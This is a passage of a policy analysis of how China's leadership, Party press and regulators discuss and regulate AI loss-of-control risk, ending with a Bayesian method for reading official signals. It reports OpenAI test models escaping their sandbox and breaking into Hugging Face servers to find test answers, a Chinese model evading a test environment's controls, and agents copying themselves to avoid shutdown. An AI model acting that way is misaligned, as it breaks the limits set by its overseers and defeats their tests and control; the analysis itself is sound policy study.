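Wen begins with the common worries that people may stop thinking for themselves and accept whatever an algorithm tells them, that workers may end up labelling data for machines, and that nobody may be able to tell real videos from fake ones. Wen then criticises those who believe that algorithms can and should direct business, society and the design of institutions. For Wen, the deeper danger comes when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question its decisions. At that point, Wen writes, people are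 no longer the masters of technology and have become "data nodes".

Hiring managers have lost control in this sense if they reject every applicant their recruitment software rates poorly and don't know why it gave those ratings, even though anyone could switch the software off.

Wen proposes remedies in the essay that suit this danger. He or she wants clear rules on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, along with ethics reviews from the research stage onwards and ways to hold companies responsible. Wen also wants the public to learn how algorithms work. The essay does not discuss agents that copy themselves to another country to avoid a shutdown, which these measures would not stop.

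The theory behind the essay makes them hard to discuss. Wen follows Marx in treating machines as extensions of human powers, and adds the classical Chinese idea that the Way (道) should govern the implement (器). Wen writes that AI, however sophisticated the algorithm, remains "materialized labor and an extension of human intellect". Yang Jianlei had used almost the same sentence a month earlier in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, whose editors offered his essay "for readers' reference". The phrase seems to have become standard among the Party's theorists.

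Yang also wrote that AI has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. He thought panic about machines replacing people could lead to serious strategic errors. If AI is only an extension of people, any danger must come from the people who make and use it.

### An escaped AI agent on *Qiushi*'s website

Nine days after Wen's essay, a commentary on the journal's website raised a different danger in discussing an incident at OpenAI, where two of the company's models had broken out of a test. The byline, "Zhong Yan" (钟言), is probably also a pen name, since it sounds like the Chinese for "honest advice".

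According to Zhong, OpenAI wanted to find out how complex a cyberattack the models could carry out, so researchers relaxed their safety limits but gave them no direct internet access. The models found a security flaw and got online. They guessed that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the examination room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

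Zhong accepted that the models had no harmful intent but found little comfort in this, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the whole planet to make them. Zhong added that even if a developer checks that everything an AI system says is safe, the system may still take hundreds or thousands of small steps that add up to something the developer never imagined.

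This is a better account of how AI could escape human control than any in the leaders' published speeches. It also shows that a machine can pursue a goal against its makers' wishes without being conscious, so the danger is compatible with Yang's view that AI has no consciousness. Zhong quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of a complete loss of control, and the sceptic Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. The commentary concluded that more and more people consider the risk real.

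Zhong proposed milder remedies than the diagnosis suggested. Zhong wanted leading companies to develop AI cautiously and add guardrails to their models, and called for limits on what agents may decide, but said China must "by no means" refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong also blamed the incident on the American government's market-led approach, and this explanation made it easier to treat loss of control as a foreign problem.

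The *People's Daily* drew a still more convenient lesson in August. Its commentator Meng Fanzhe accepted that governance had not kept up with the technology. He then pointed out that Hugging Face's engineers had used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, after safety limits stopped several closed models from helping. Hugging Face has confirmed this, but it suggests that open models help after an escape, not that they prevent one. That same month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

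### The November warning of an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump, a *Qiushi* article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs's summary does not name the author or give the article's place in the journal. The date would fit the year's 22nd issue, since *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and the mid-July issue was the 14th.

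The warning connects three ideas that earlier Chinese texts had mostly treated separately. The first is that AI's abilities could jump suddenly. According to the Straits Times, the AI safety framework of September 2025, published under the internet regulator, had already raised the possibility of an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. People can correct a system that improves gradually, but after a sudden jump they might find out too late that their controls no longer work.

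The second idea is that the AI's goals differ from what people expect. Zhong's commentary had explained how this could happen when people give a machine too narrow a goal. The November wording goes a little further by referring to AI developing such goals, which suggests they could arise even if its makers had specified the task sensibly.

The third idea, a threat to human survival, follows from the other two only if a system with the wrong goals can also resist correction and take what it needs. The regulator's framework was referring to these abilities when it mentioned resources and power. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle of preventing loss of control was also meant to guard against risks to human survival.

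Translating 智能爆发 more loosely as "intelligence burst" would not change much here, because a fast increase in ability followed by a threat to human survival is alarming in either translation.

As jacquesthibs notes, the article does not call for slowing AI development, which is in line with what the Party press had written since July. Yet Chinese companies are working on advances that might lead to an intelligence explosion. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the journal's editors believed this work might soon threaten human survival, it would be strange for them not to call for slowing it. They may think the danger is distant or that better safety research will be enough, or they may consider the pace of development a matter for the leadership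 rather than for a journal.

### Whether the warning changes policy

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The earlier examples are consistent with this claim. Zeng's interview was at least as alarming and its recommendations went further, but it was one scientist's opinion in a newspaper. The regulator's framework was official, but it came from a much lower level than the Central Committee. Zhong's commentary appeared only on *Qiushi*'s website.

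The November article is stronger evidence than these sources, but how much stronger depends on who signed it. If the journal's editorial department did, the leadership very probably approved of the argument. If a scholar did, the article would be closer to Zeng's interview, though in a more important publication.

Other readers may regard the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. This does not contradict Sheehan, who was describing the language and the outlet. A Party journal can print a new idea without any decision by the Politburo, to see how officials react or because its editors think members should know about it.

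The July essay in *Qiushi* said that people might surrender their judgement to AI. Four months later, the journal said that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Both dangers are real, but they call for different remedies, and publication in *Qiushi* does not make the later text replace the earlier one. The Party's theorists seem to be discussing several ideas of what could go wrong.

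A better sign of a policy shift would be officials repeating the new phrase, as they do with the fixed formulas the leadership adopts. An article of 1 December suggests they had not yet begun to do so. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the *People's Daily* about keeping AI safe and controllable, and *Qiushi*'s website reposted his article. He quoted Xi's July speech at length but did not mention an intelligence explosion.

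Zhang did mention "system loss of control", which he listed with malicious misuse as a source of derivative risks. He put errors such as invented facts among the inherent and application risks. The agent that evades a shutdown would fit better among the inherent risks. His remedies included closer monitoring of high-risk systems, records of what they do, adversarial tests and a human who can step in when they fail. These would help against many kinds of failure, but Zhang did not consider what to do if a system became too capable for the human to stop. He may have finished the article before 16 November, and he is a provincial official, so his not using the new phrase is only weak evidence.

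## Whether rules, institutions and spending match the words

Chinese officials have written many documents on AI risk since 2024, some of which describe AI escaping human control in more detail than Xi has in public. Few of these documents require anyone to act on the risk. China's binding AI rules mostly cover what models write, how companies handle data and, since October 2026, how companies transfer AI technology abroad.

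### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. Its likely source is the Third Plenum's 2024 decision, which had grouped AI safety with public dangers such as accidents and epidemics. Xi's speech asking the Politburo for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response came two months after the plan, so the plan can't be a response to it.

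AI appears once in the plan, at the end of a long list of things that local governments and ministries should monitor. The list starts with weather and earthquakes and also includes plant pests, crowd movements and unusual activity in financial markets.

The plan's definition of emergencies does not mention AI. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. Accidents include breaches of network, data and information security, which the plan assigns to the internet regulator. If a criminal used AI to engineer a virus, the health commission would take charge of the outbreak, but no agency would clearly have to deal with the AI model.

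The Chinese text shows that someone on the leadership's drafting teams thought AI could cause an emergency of some size. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They take AI's place near earthquakes and infectious diseases on the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, defined as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. But the list also includes plant pests, so AI's inclusion doesn't show that the drafters considered its risks catastrophic.

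The plan binds officials throughout the government, who can be punished for failing to write the emergency plans it requires. But AI is not one of its types of emergency, so it doesn't clearly require anyone to write a plan for AI.

A standards committee under the internet regulator has filled part of this gap. In September 2025 it issued an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide lists ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and the incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. It also recommends automatic monitoring of users' prompts and the model's answers. This would help a company notice a user trying to write malware, but it would be less useful against an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's machines, where the company could no longer see its inputs and outputs.

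### Loss of control in the governance frameworks

The same committee and the national computer emergency response team published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times, even the first version did not rule out AI becoming self-aware and seeking power. The 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

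The revision also uses "loss of control" in another sense, to warn of losing control over the knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that models absorb during training. This knowledge could get out through a model that does exactly what its user asks. Even the most specific official text on the subject therefore uses the same phrase for two dangers that need different tests.

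The framework is voluntary, but the Carnegie Endowment considers it a useful guide to how China's AI policy community thinks, and says it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The framework includes a scale for grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is and where and how widely people use it. Regulators are supposed to adapt this scale to their own sectors, so an agent that runs a port could face stricter rules than one that books restaurants.

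*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin 2025), an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, describes the revised framework as the joint work of the government, professional and research institutions and leading companies. The first version started from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 "inherent" risk was already one of the framework's three categories, almost two years before Xi used the term in Shanghai. Xi's speechwriters may have taken the term from the framework, which would mean that the regulator's experts were ahead of the leadership's speeches.

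### What developers must test before release

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI model capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must first register the model and pass a security assessment. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

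Under a national standard of April 2025, a company first documents its training data, how that data was labelled and how it plans to monitor the model in use. It then tests the model for 31 security risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues treat both steps as conditions for release.

The 31 risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The required tests do not cover dangerous capabilities. A new model that gave acceptable answers about politics and did well on the other listed risks could therefore pass even if it could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent and copy itself to another server when its operator tried to delete it.

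The people who write these standards know about such dangers. A February 2024 draft lists self-copying, malware, and biological and chemical weapons among the long-term risks that developers should pay close attention to.

A revision in October 2025 added AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, with provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. These provisions are the closest match in binding law to the plenum's call for an oversight system, though their language is general. The State Council has included a broader AI law in its plans since 2023. In August 2026 the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into such legislation, so the law is probably still some way off.

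Some Chinese organisations test for dangerous capabilities without being told to. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published results for 15 models that write code and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code out of a model. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-copying and offensive hacking but has not released the results. Concordia AI found in a survey that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results.

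### The safety association and company promises

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has worked through voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised a state-backed industry alliance that they would assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the association convened the session at which companies updated these commitments. The new version includes a commitment to look harder at the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

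This wording is vague, and it concerns what people do with AI rather than what AI might do by itself. It also falls short of the association's stated aim of setting early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published more specific thresholds the same month. In their framework, a model that reaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can stop its development or release. The framework also covers loss of control, but it is a template for companies to copy and has no official force.

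The record on past promises is a reason for caution. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published one, but neither had five of the other 17.

### A proposal to use the emergency-management phases

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose a way to turn Xi's request for monitoring, warning and response into something regulators could enforce. They want developers to adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model develops a particular dangerous ability. For example, it might promise not to release the weights of any model that can plan a cyberattack on a power grid without help.

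China's emergency law divides the handling of a disaster into four phases, and the paper suggests measures for each.

| Phase | Measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds and decide what safeguards each one triggers |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for AI copying itself across data centres |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the model; report to the authorities |
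| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise the policy; rehearse |

The safety policies belong mainly to the first two phases. Under the proposal, a company could register a model only if it had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The policy would have to include thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the company had a plan before a model reached them. The paper compares this to earthquake monitoring, in which instruments detect tremors before most people feel them.

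The proposal suits China well because it would add two requirements to an existing registration system. Officials who know about floods and epidemics would also recognise the four phases. The proposal's weaknesses, which the paper mostly admits, are that such policies cover only dangers somebody has thought of and can measure, and that companies would partly be checking themselves. Companies can also weaken their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

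When the paper appeared in June 2026, no Chinese rule required these tests or policies. The paper shows how far the registration rules still were from what Xi had asked for in April 2025, but the idea comes from academics and is not evidence of what Xi intends.

### Rules for AI agents

The government has acted fastest on agents. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misinterpret an instruction and delete a user's emails or essential production data. The industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

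This is the clearest case of Chinese officials monitoring an AI system, issuing a warning and intervening. But the danger was ordinary, because anyone who noticed the agent deleting files could still stop it.

In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for agents in general. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, two months before Xi first spoke publicly about loss of control of AI. He had told the Politburo in January to prepare for technology getting out of control, and the regulator may have been following that speech, which *Qiushi* had not yet printed. It could equally have been reacting to OpenClaw or repeating its own framework.

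The duty to block improper behaviour would apply to an agent that copies itself abroad to avoid a shutdown. But a company could claim to have improved its ability to block an agent without testing whether the agent resists. The newspaper's account of the guidelines mentions no penalty, and it is too early to know how strictly officials will apply them.

The regulator put forward an initiative on the global governance of agents in July. In DigiChina's forum on the World AI Conference, Johanna Costigan pointed out that the initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This would reassure governments that don't want foreign rules, but make it harder to agree on a common limit to what agents may do.

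### Open models and the October export rules

Reports that China might restrict its open models appeared ten days before Xi praised open source in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Nothing had been decided, and the options described in Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

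Analysts disagreed about the motive from the start. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, pointed to growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described an effort to keep strategically important technology in China.

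Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against taking Xi's July speech as a promise that open releases would continue. Xi's phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 AI plan, and his next point was about security and control. Webster argued that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but allowed them, so it did not consider their risks unacceptable. He thought a growing threat of cyberattacks on China might change that judgement, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the state watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise.

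On 16 October 2026, the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. The controls would apply when a company transfers restricted technology abroad or installs a model containing it on servers there. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simplified licences.

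The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. One part has applied since the day the draft came out, requiring exporters to register certain transfers. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

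The commerce ministry gave safety as part of the reason, saying it wanted to prevent the misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves and could threaten critical infrastructure. The government also cited the need to keep AI "under human control", Xi's phrase from July.

The draft's contents fit a fear of leakage better. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, core government work or key information systems. It would also ban the export of designs for some advanced AI chips. These are mostly secrets that a rival could exploit, and analysts told the newspaper that the list had to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

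The draft's treatment of open models also suggests that preventing misuse is not its main purpose. A rule meant mainly to prevent misuse would be strictest on open releases, because developers can't monitor or recall them, but the draft makes such releases easy and doesn't restrict what people inside China may download.

Safety could become more important later. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Thorbecke argued that Beijing was still allowing open models but making clear that it could stop them. Through registration, officials will now know which companies plan to release which models. If they also start asking what those models can do, registration could become a safety check without a new law.

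### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, is the largest institution to come out of Xi's calls for global AI governance. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described it in DigiChina's forum as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thought it was a more attractive offer than China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations, but wanted to see a broader range of countries join.

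This description includes no safety function for the organisation, such as testing models or investigating incidents. When Ding Xuexiang promoted it to foreign executives in October, he spoke of "common security" but didn't explain how the organisation would provide it.

Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released at the previous year's conference, calls for a risk-testing system, sharing of threat information and emergency response mechanisms. It also suggests that countries recognise each other's security assessments. A body with 29 members would be a natural place to organise this work, though the plan is not binding and mostly concerns development and access.

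An arrangement with the United States is more clearly connected to safety. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI. If an agent from a Chinese company copied itself to American servers, officials in Beijing could use the channel to ask for help shutting it down. As far as is publicly known, the channel does not require either side to report anything.

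### Money for safety

The documents that call for safety work do not state how much the government will spend on it. The action plan calls for more investment in research to make AI safer and easier to understand, but gives no amount. The emergency plan directs local governments to budget for preventing and handling emergencies, but sets nothing aside for AI. Ministries may pay for safety research through ordinary science grants, which these documents would not mention, so the lack of a figure isn't evidence that they spend little.

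The leaders' priorities are hard to check. For AI Plus, an official can compare the use of AI agents in his province with the national targets, but he has no such number for safety, whether in money, staff or models tested.

### Phrases, actions and gaps

The table matches the leaders' phrases with the closest measures, some of which are older than the phrase.

| Leaders' phrase | Action | Gap |
|---|---|---|
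| "Institute oversight systems" for AI safety (July 2024) | Cybersecurity Law revised in October 2025 | General wording; a broader AI law is still at the research stage |
| "Monitoring, early warning and emergency response" (April 2025) | AI on the national monitoring list, February 2025; emergency guide, September 2025 | AI is not a defined type of emergency; the guide is only advice |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" (since 2018) | Registration before release; tests for 31 risks | No required tests for dangerous capabilities |
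| "Loss of control" of AI (July 2026) | Governance frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | Not binding |
| "Always under human control" (July 2026) | Curbs on OpenClaw, early 2026; guidelines on agents, May 2026 | No known test of whether an agent resists being stopped |
| "Encourage open source" (July 2026) | Draft export list with simplified licences, October 2026 | Covers transfers abroad, not what a model can do |
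| "Common security" (October 2026) | World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | No known role in testing models or handling incidents |

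## How far public signals reveal private understanding

The gap between China's warnings about AI and its rules could mean that the leaders don't believe the warnings, or only that the bureaucracy is slow. To tell which, outsiders have to infer what a few men think from texts that the same men approve for publication. Analysts have made such inferences about closed governments since the Second World War, and archives have shown whether some of those inferences were right.

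### From a sentence to a belief

Suppose an analyst reads that Xi Jinping wants measures against loss of control of AI, and concludes that he fears such a loss. That conclusion depends on four premises: the text reflects Xi's own view, the drafters chose its wording with care, writing for the intended audience did not distort the message, and the translation keeps its meaning.

An approved text is only a partial guide to the leader's view. It records what the leadership wants officials to act on, and may leave out what Xi feels strongly about. For example, the official readout omitted his July 2025 complaint about provinces all choosing AI and computing power.

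The easiest premise to defend is that the documents are carefully worded. The verb "establish" in the 2024 plenum's clause on AI safety oversight shows that the drafters wanted something new, but it doesn't show which danger they had in mind.

Audiences affect the texts. In July 2026, Xi gave AI risk more prominence when speaking to foreign guests in Shanghai than he had when speaking to Chinese scientists nine days earlier. An analyst who had only one of the speeches would misjudge how much weight he usually gives the subject.

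Translation can undermine an inference from a leader's wording. In DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 study session, Scott Singer argued that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from safety-minded scientists. Xi had said "international" rather than "global", which makes the argument much weaker.

The analyst's conclusion depends on all four premises, so it can be shaky even if each premise is reasonable. If, for illustration, each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold only 41 percent of the time. If one premise failed, Xi might still fear loss of control, but the text would no longer be good evidence that he does.

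### What archives later showed

The best test of this kind of reading is the analysis of Nazi propaganda during the Second World War by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), an American government office that monitored foreign media. Its analysts studied the propaganda to work out what the German leadership expected and planned. They inferred the purpose of a broadcast from their knowledge of how German media usually operated, then asked which expectation or policy would explain that purpose.

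One of these analysts, Alexander George, later compared his colleagues' inferences with captured German records, including the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal FBIS memo, reports that he found 81 percent of the inferences accurate. The figure covers only inferences that George could score, according to the CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of his book from the agency's files. The inference "Xi takes the risks of AI seriously" is too vague to score, even with full access to China's archives.

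The record is much worse for Chinese elite politics. In *Elite CCP Power Struggles*, an interview by Schneider (2023), Joseph Torigian, who studies Soviet and Chinese power struggles, cites work by Frederick Teiwes showing that most of what people wrote about the Chinese struggles at the time was wrong. Even very senior officials often misread the signals.

Torigian's example is a slogan from the late 1970s, the "Two Whatevers", which committed the Party to all of Mao's decisions and instructions. Many in the elite took it to mean that the veterans Mao had purged would not return and that the economy would not change. But Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, was already bringing the veterans back and rethinking economic policy. According to Torigian, the slogan was meant to hold the Party together under Mao's name while its leaders changed particular policies. People who compared the slogan with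 Hua's actions had a better chance of understanding it than those who studied only its words.

These two records are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. George's colleagues asked what a government at war expected to happen, while Teiwes studied rivalries that leaders work hard to hide. Xi's beliefs about AI probably fall in between, since he has less reason to hide them than a plan to remove a rival, but doesn't need the public to know them.

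Leaders may understand more than their statements suggest. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor wrote to George III of Britain that he had "no use for your country's manufactures". Since the 1920s, historians, journalists and teachers have quoted this as proof that he did not understand the rising power of the West. *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III* compares the letter with more than 600 documents about the British embassy that a Beijing archive published in 1996. The documents show that after rejecting Britain's demands for trade and territory, the emperor warned the governors of his coastal provinces that England was stronger and fiercer than other Western countries. He told them to strengthen their defences and to give the British merchants no excuse for a fight.

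The letter was meant for a foreign king, and the emperor gave his assessment of the threat in orders to his own officials. The misreading lasted partly because the scholars who first published documents from the archive, in the 1920s, chose ones about court ceremony and left out the military response. This eighteenth-century case shows that a ruler can sound ignorant in public of a danger he is preparing for in private, though one case can't show how often public texts mislead. Outsiders have no equivalent of those 600 documents for AI.

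### Where readings go wrong

Analysts can interpret a warning by comparing it with earlier ones. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft. Military action had not followed the previous 495, so an analyst could safely assume this one would be no different. In December 1978, FBIS staff checked their files and found that China's latest warnings to Vietnam contained threats it had not used since its 1962 war with India, and two months later Chinese troops entered Vietnam.

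The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" is weak evidence of a new fear, because Xi has used it since 2018. His July 2026 demand that AI always remain under human control also repeats an older idea. Sheehan found it in ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in October 2023.

Xi began to speak of "loss of control" of AI more recently, so the phrase deserves more attention. But the analysts of 1978 could look up what had happened the last time China used such words. Nobody can do this yet for Xi's remarks about AI, because he has made too few.

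Even a deliberate change in a Party formula can be hard to explain. From 1964 the Party listed its "four modernizations" in a fixed order, with agriculture first. In February 1981 the official media suddenly put industry first and kept it there. Miller's *Valedictory*, her last article as general editor of *China Leadership Monitor*, uses this case to show how consistent such formulas are. Analysts knew the change was intentional, but the Party never explained it authoritatively, so they had to guess the reason.

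Some readings of Xi's remarks on AI rely on small changes in wording. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (10 July 2026) said his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong", quoting his 8 July remark about an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The phrase does imply that something is already visible, but it refers to both benefits and risks, and Xi was speaking of other frontier technologies as well as AI.

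When documents are drafted by committee, ministries that disagree can often agree on a vague word. According to The Economist, in 2024 the industry ministry was telling researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. A planned national AI law dropped off the government's agenda because of these disagreements. Wording that all the ministries could accept may not express what any of them thinks, and is even less likely to express what Xi thinks.

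According to Miller, the Party's restricted-circulation "internal" (内部) publications carry competing opinions before a decision, and public media explain the decision afterwards. If officials have argued about whether AI could escape human control, the argument is probably in documents that outsiders cannot read, and gossip is a poor substitute for them. Miller, who worked for the American government for 18 years, assumes that contacts who claim to know what is happening in the leadership compound don't know, and that those who decline to talk probably do.

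In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI, at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Sheehan did not consider this definitive evidence that top leaders were concerned. The declaration placed no new requirements on China, and signing it let Beijing keep its seat in talks about international rules. The government could have signed for that reason alone, even if it thought the risks were science fiction.

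Leaders may also warn about AI to calm their own public. *Technological trade-offs* (2026) describes hundreds of people, mostly pensioners and students, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in March 2026 to install the AI agent OpenClaw. Some users then lost sensitive data. A government worried about public anger over such incidents has good reason to talk about controlling AI, whatever it thinks about the risk of AI systems resisting shutdown.

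The meetings that three provinces held after the April 2025 study session were an example of what Lingua Sinica calls *biaotai* (表态), a ritual declaration of agreement. The officials were echoing Xi, so the meetings provide no evidence of what he believes beyond his own statements. Many commentaries in the Party press have the same problem.

Other articles appear in the press because they sell. Miller names the *Global Times* as the prime example of a publication with sensational content, although it belongs to the publishers of the *People's Daily*. Its September 2026 report on a "doomsday warning" from Anthropic's researchers may therefore reflect what attracts readers as much as what worries the Party.

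Analysts may find only the signals they expect. In 1942 American analysts searched German propaganda for signs that Berlin expected an Allied landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Nobody had told them to look for concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed that November. The British did look for it and did better, according to the CIA review.

Readers of Xi's speeches also start with different questions. In the DigiChina forum, Singer saw a sign of coming regulation in the April 2025 readout, Paul Triolo saw a contest for AI supremacy, and Kristy Loke saw a plan to win through adoption. Kevin Neville warns against treating China's AI policy as exceptional. Analysts can use that warning to check their readings by asking whether they would draw the same conclusion from a remark about AI risk if a European prime minister had made it.

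### How much a warning or a rule should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, helps show why some signals matter more than others. A signal's weight depends on how much more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The numbers below are illustrative.

Say an analyst starts out 30 percent confident that China's leaders seriously fear loss of control. Then they issue a public warning. Leaders who feared it would be 90 percent likely to do so. Leaders who did not would still be 60 percent likely to, because warnings are cheap and good for diplomacy. The new estimate is

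0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39 percent.

Suppose the government next adopts a binding and burdensome rule, such as a ban on companies releasing any model until testing shows that it doesn't resist being shut down. Leaders who feared losing control of AI would be 50 percent likely to adopt such a rule, and other leaders 10 percent likely.

| Signal | Likelihood if they fear it | Likelihood if they do not | Estimate afterwards |
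|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| Public warning | 90% | 60% | about 39% |
| Binding, costly rule | 50% | 10% | about 76% |

Leaders are less likely to issue the rule than the warning, whether or not they are fearful. But the rule is much stronger evidence of fear, because fearful leaders are five times as likely as others to issue it, and only one and a half times as likely to issue the warning.

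The calculation assumes that the warning does not change the chance of the rule being adopted, whether or not the leaders are afraid. This assumption is doubtful in China, where officials often write rules because Xi has said something. If leaders without this fear had a 25 percent chance of adopting the rule after a warning, rather than 10 percent, the estimated probability that the leaders are afraid would be about 56 percent instead of 76.

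The analyst should also update if no rule follows a warning. With the original numbers, the estimate would then be about 26 percent, slightly below where it started. China is closer to this case at the end of 2026, because it has the warnings but no known requirement to test whether a model resists being stopped. However, less than five months have passed since Xi first spoke publicly about loss of control of AI, and the absence of a rule would be stronger evidence if it lasted another two years.

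A rule also requires a sacrifice only if officials enforce it. In November 2022 China's internet regulator required digital watermarks on AI-generated video. The China Media Project found that by September 2024 some major companies were removing them for paying subscribers, and that the authorities seemed to be tolerating this. An unenforced ban on dangerous models would be about as good evidence of leaders' views as a speech.

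### Why silence about AGI is weak evidence

The same method works for omissions. Suppose leaders who expected AGI soon would leave the term out of a readout 70 percent of the time, and leaders who didn't expect it soon would do so 90 percent of the time. An analyst who began with a 30 percent probability that the leaders expected AGI soon would lower that estimate only to 25 percent after seeing a readout without the term.

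Leaders who expect AGI have reasons not to mention it, such as the risk of tighter American export controls, so the 70 percent figure may not be too high. According to the CIA review, George also considered that a government might skip propaganda before a major action.

Repeated omissions of AGI from readouts are weaker evidence than they seem, because drafters copy from earlier texts. If the analyst treated ten omissions as separate evidence, the estimate would fall from 30 to about 3 percent, even though a single decision to avoid the term could explain all ten.

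What the state does is a better guide to its leaders' views than what it omits, but only if different views would lead to different actions. China Brief argued in October 2025 that anyone who thinks the Party is indifferent to AGI has overlooked how the system works. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards for evaluating models, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. This is a good argument against indifference, but it doesn't show that the leaders expect AGI, because a government that wanted only better factory software would pay for most of the same things.

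### The 2024 debate over whether Xi was a "doomer"
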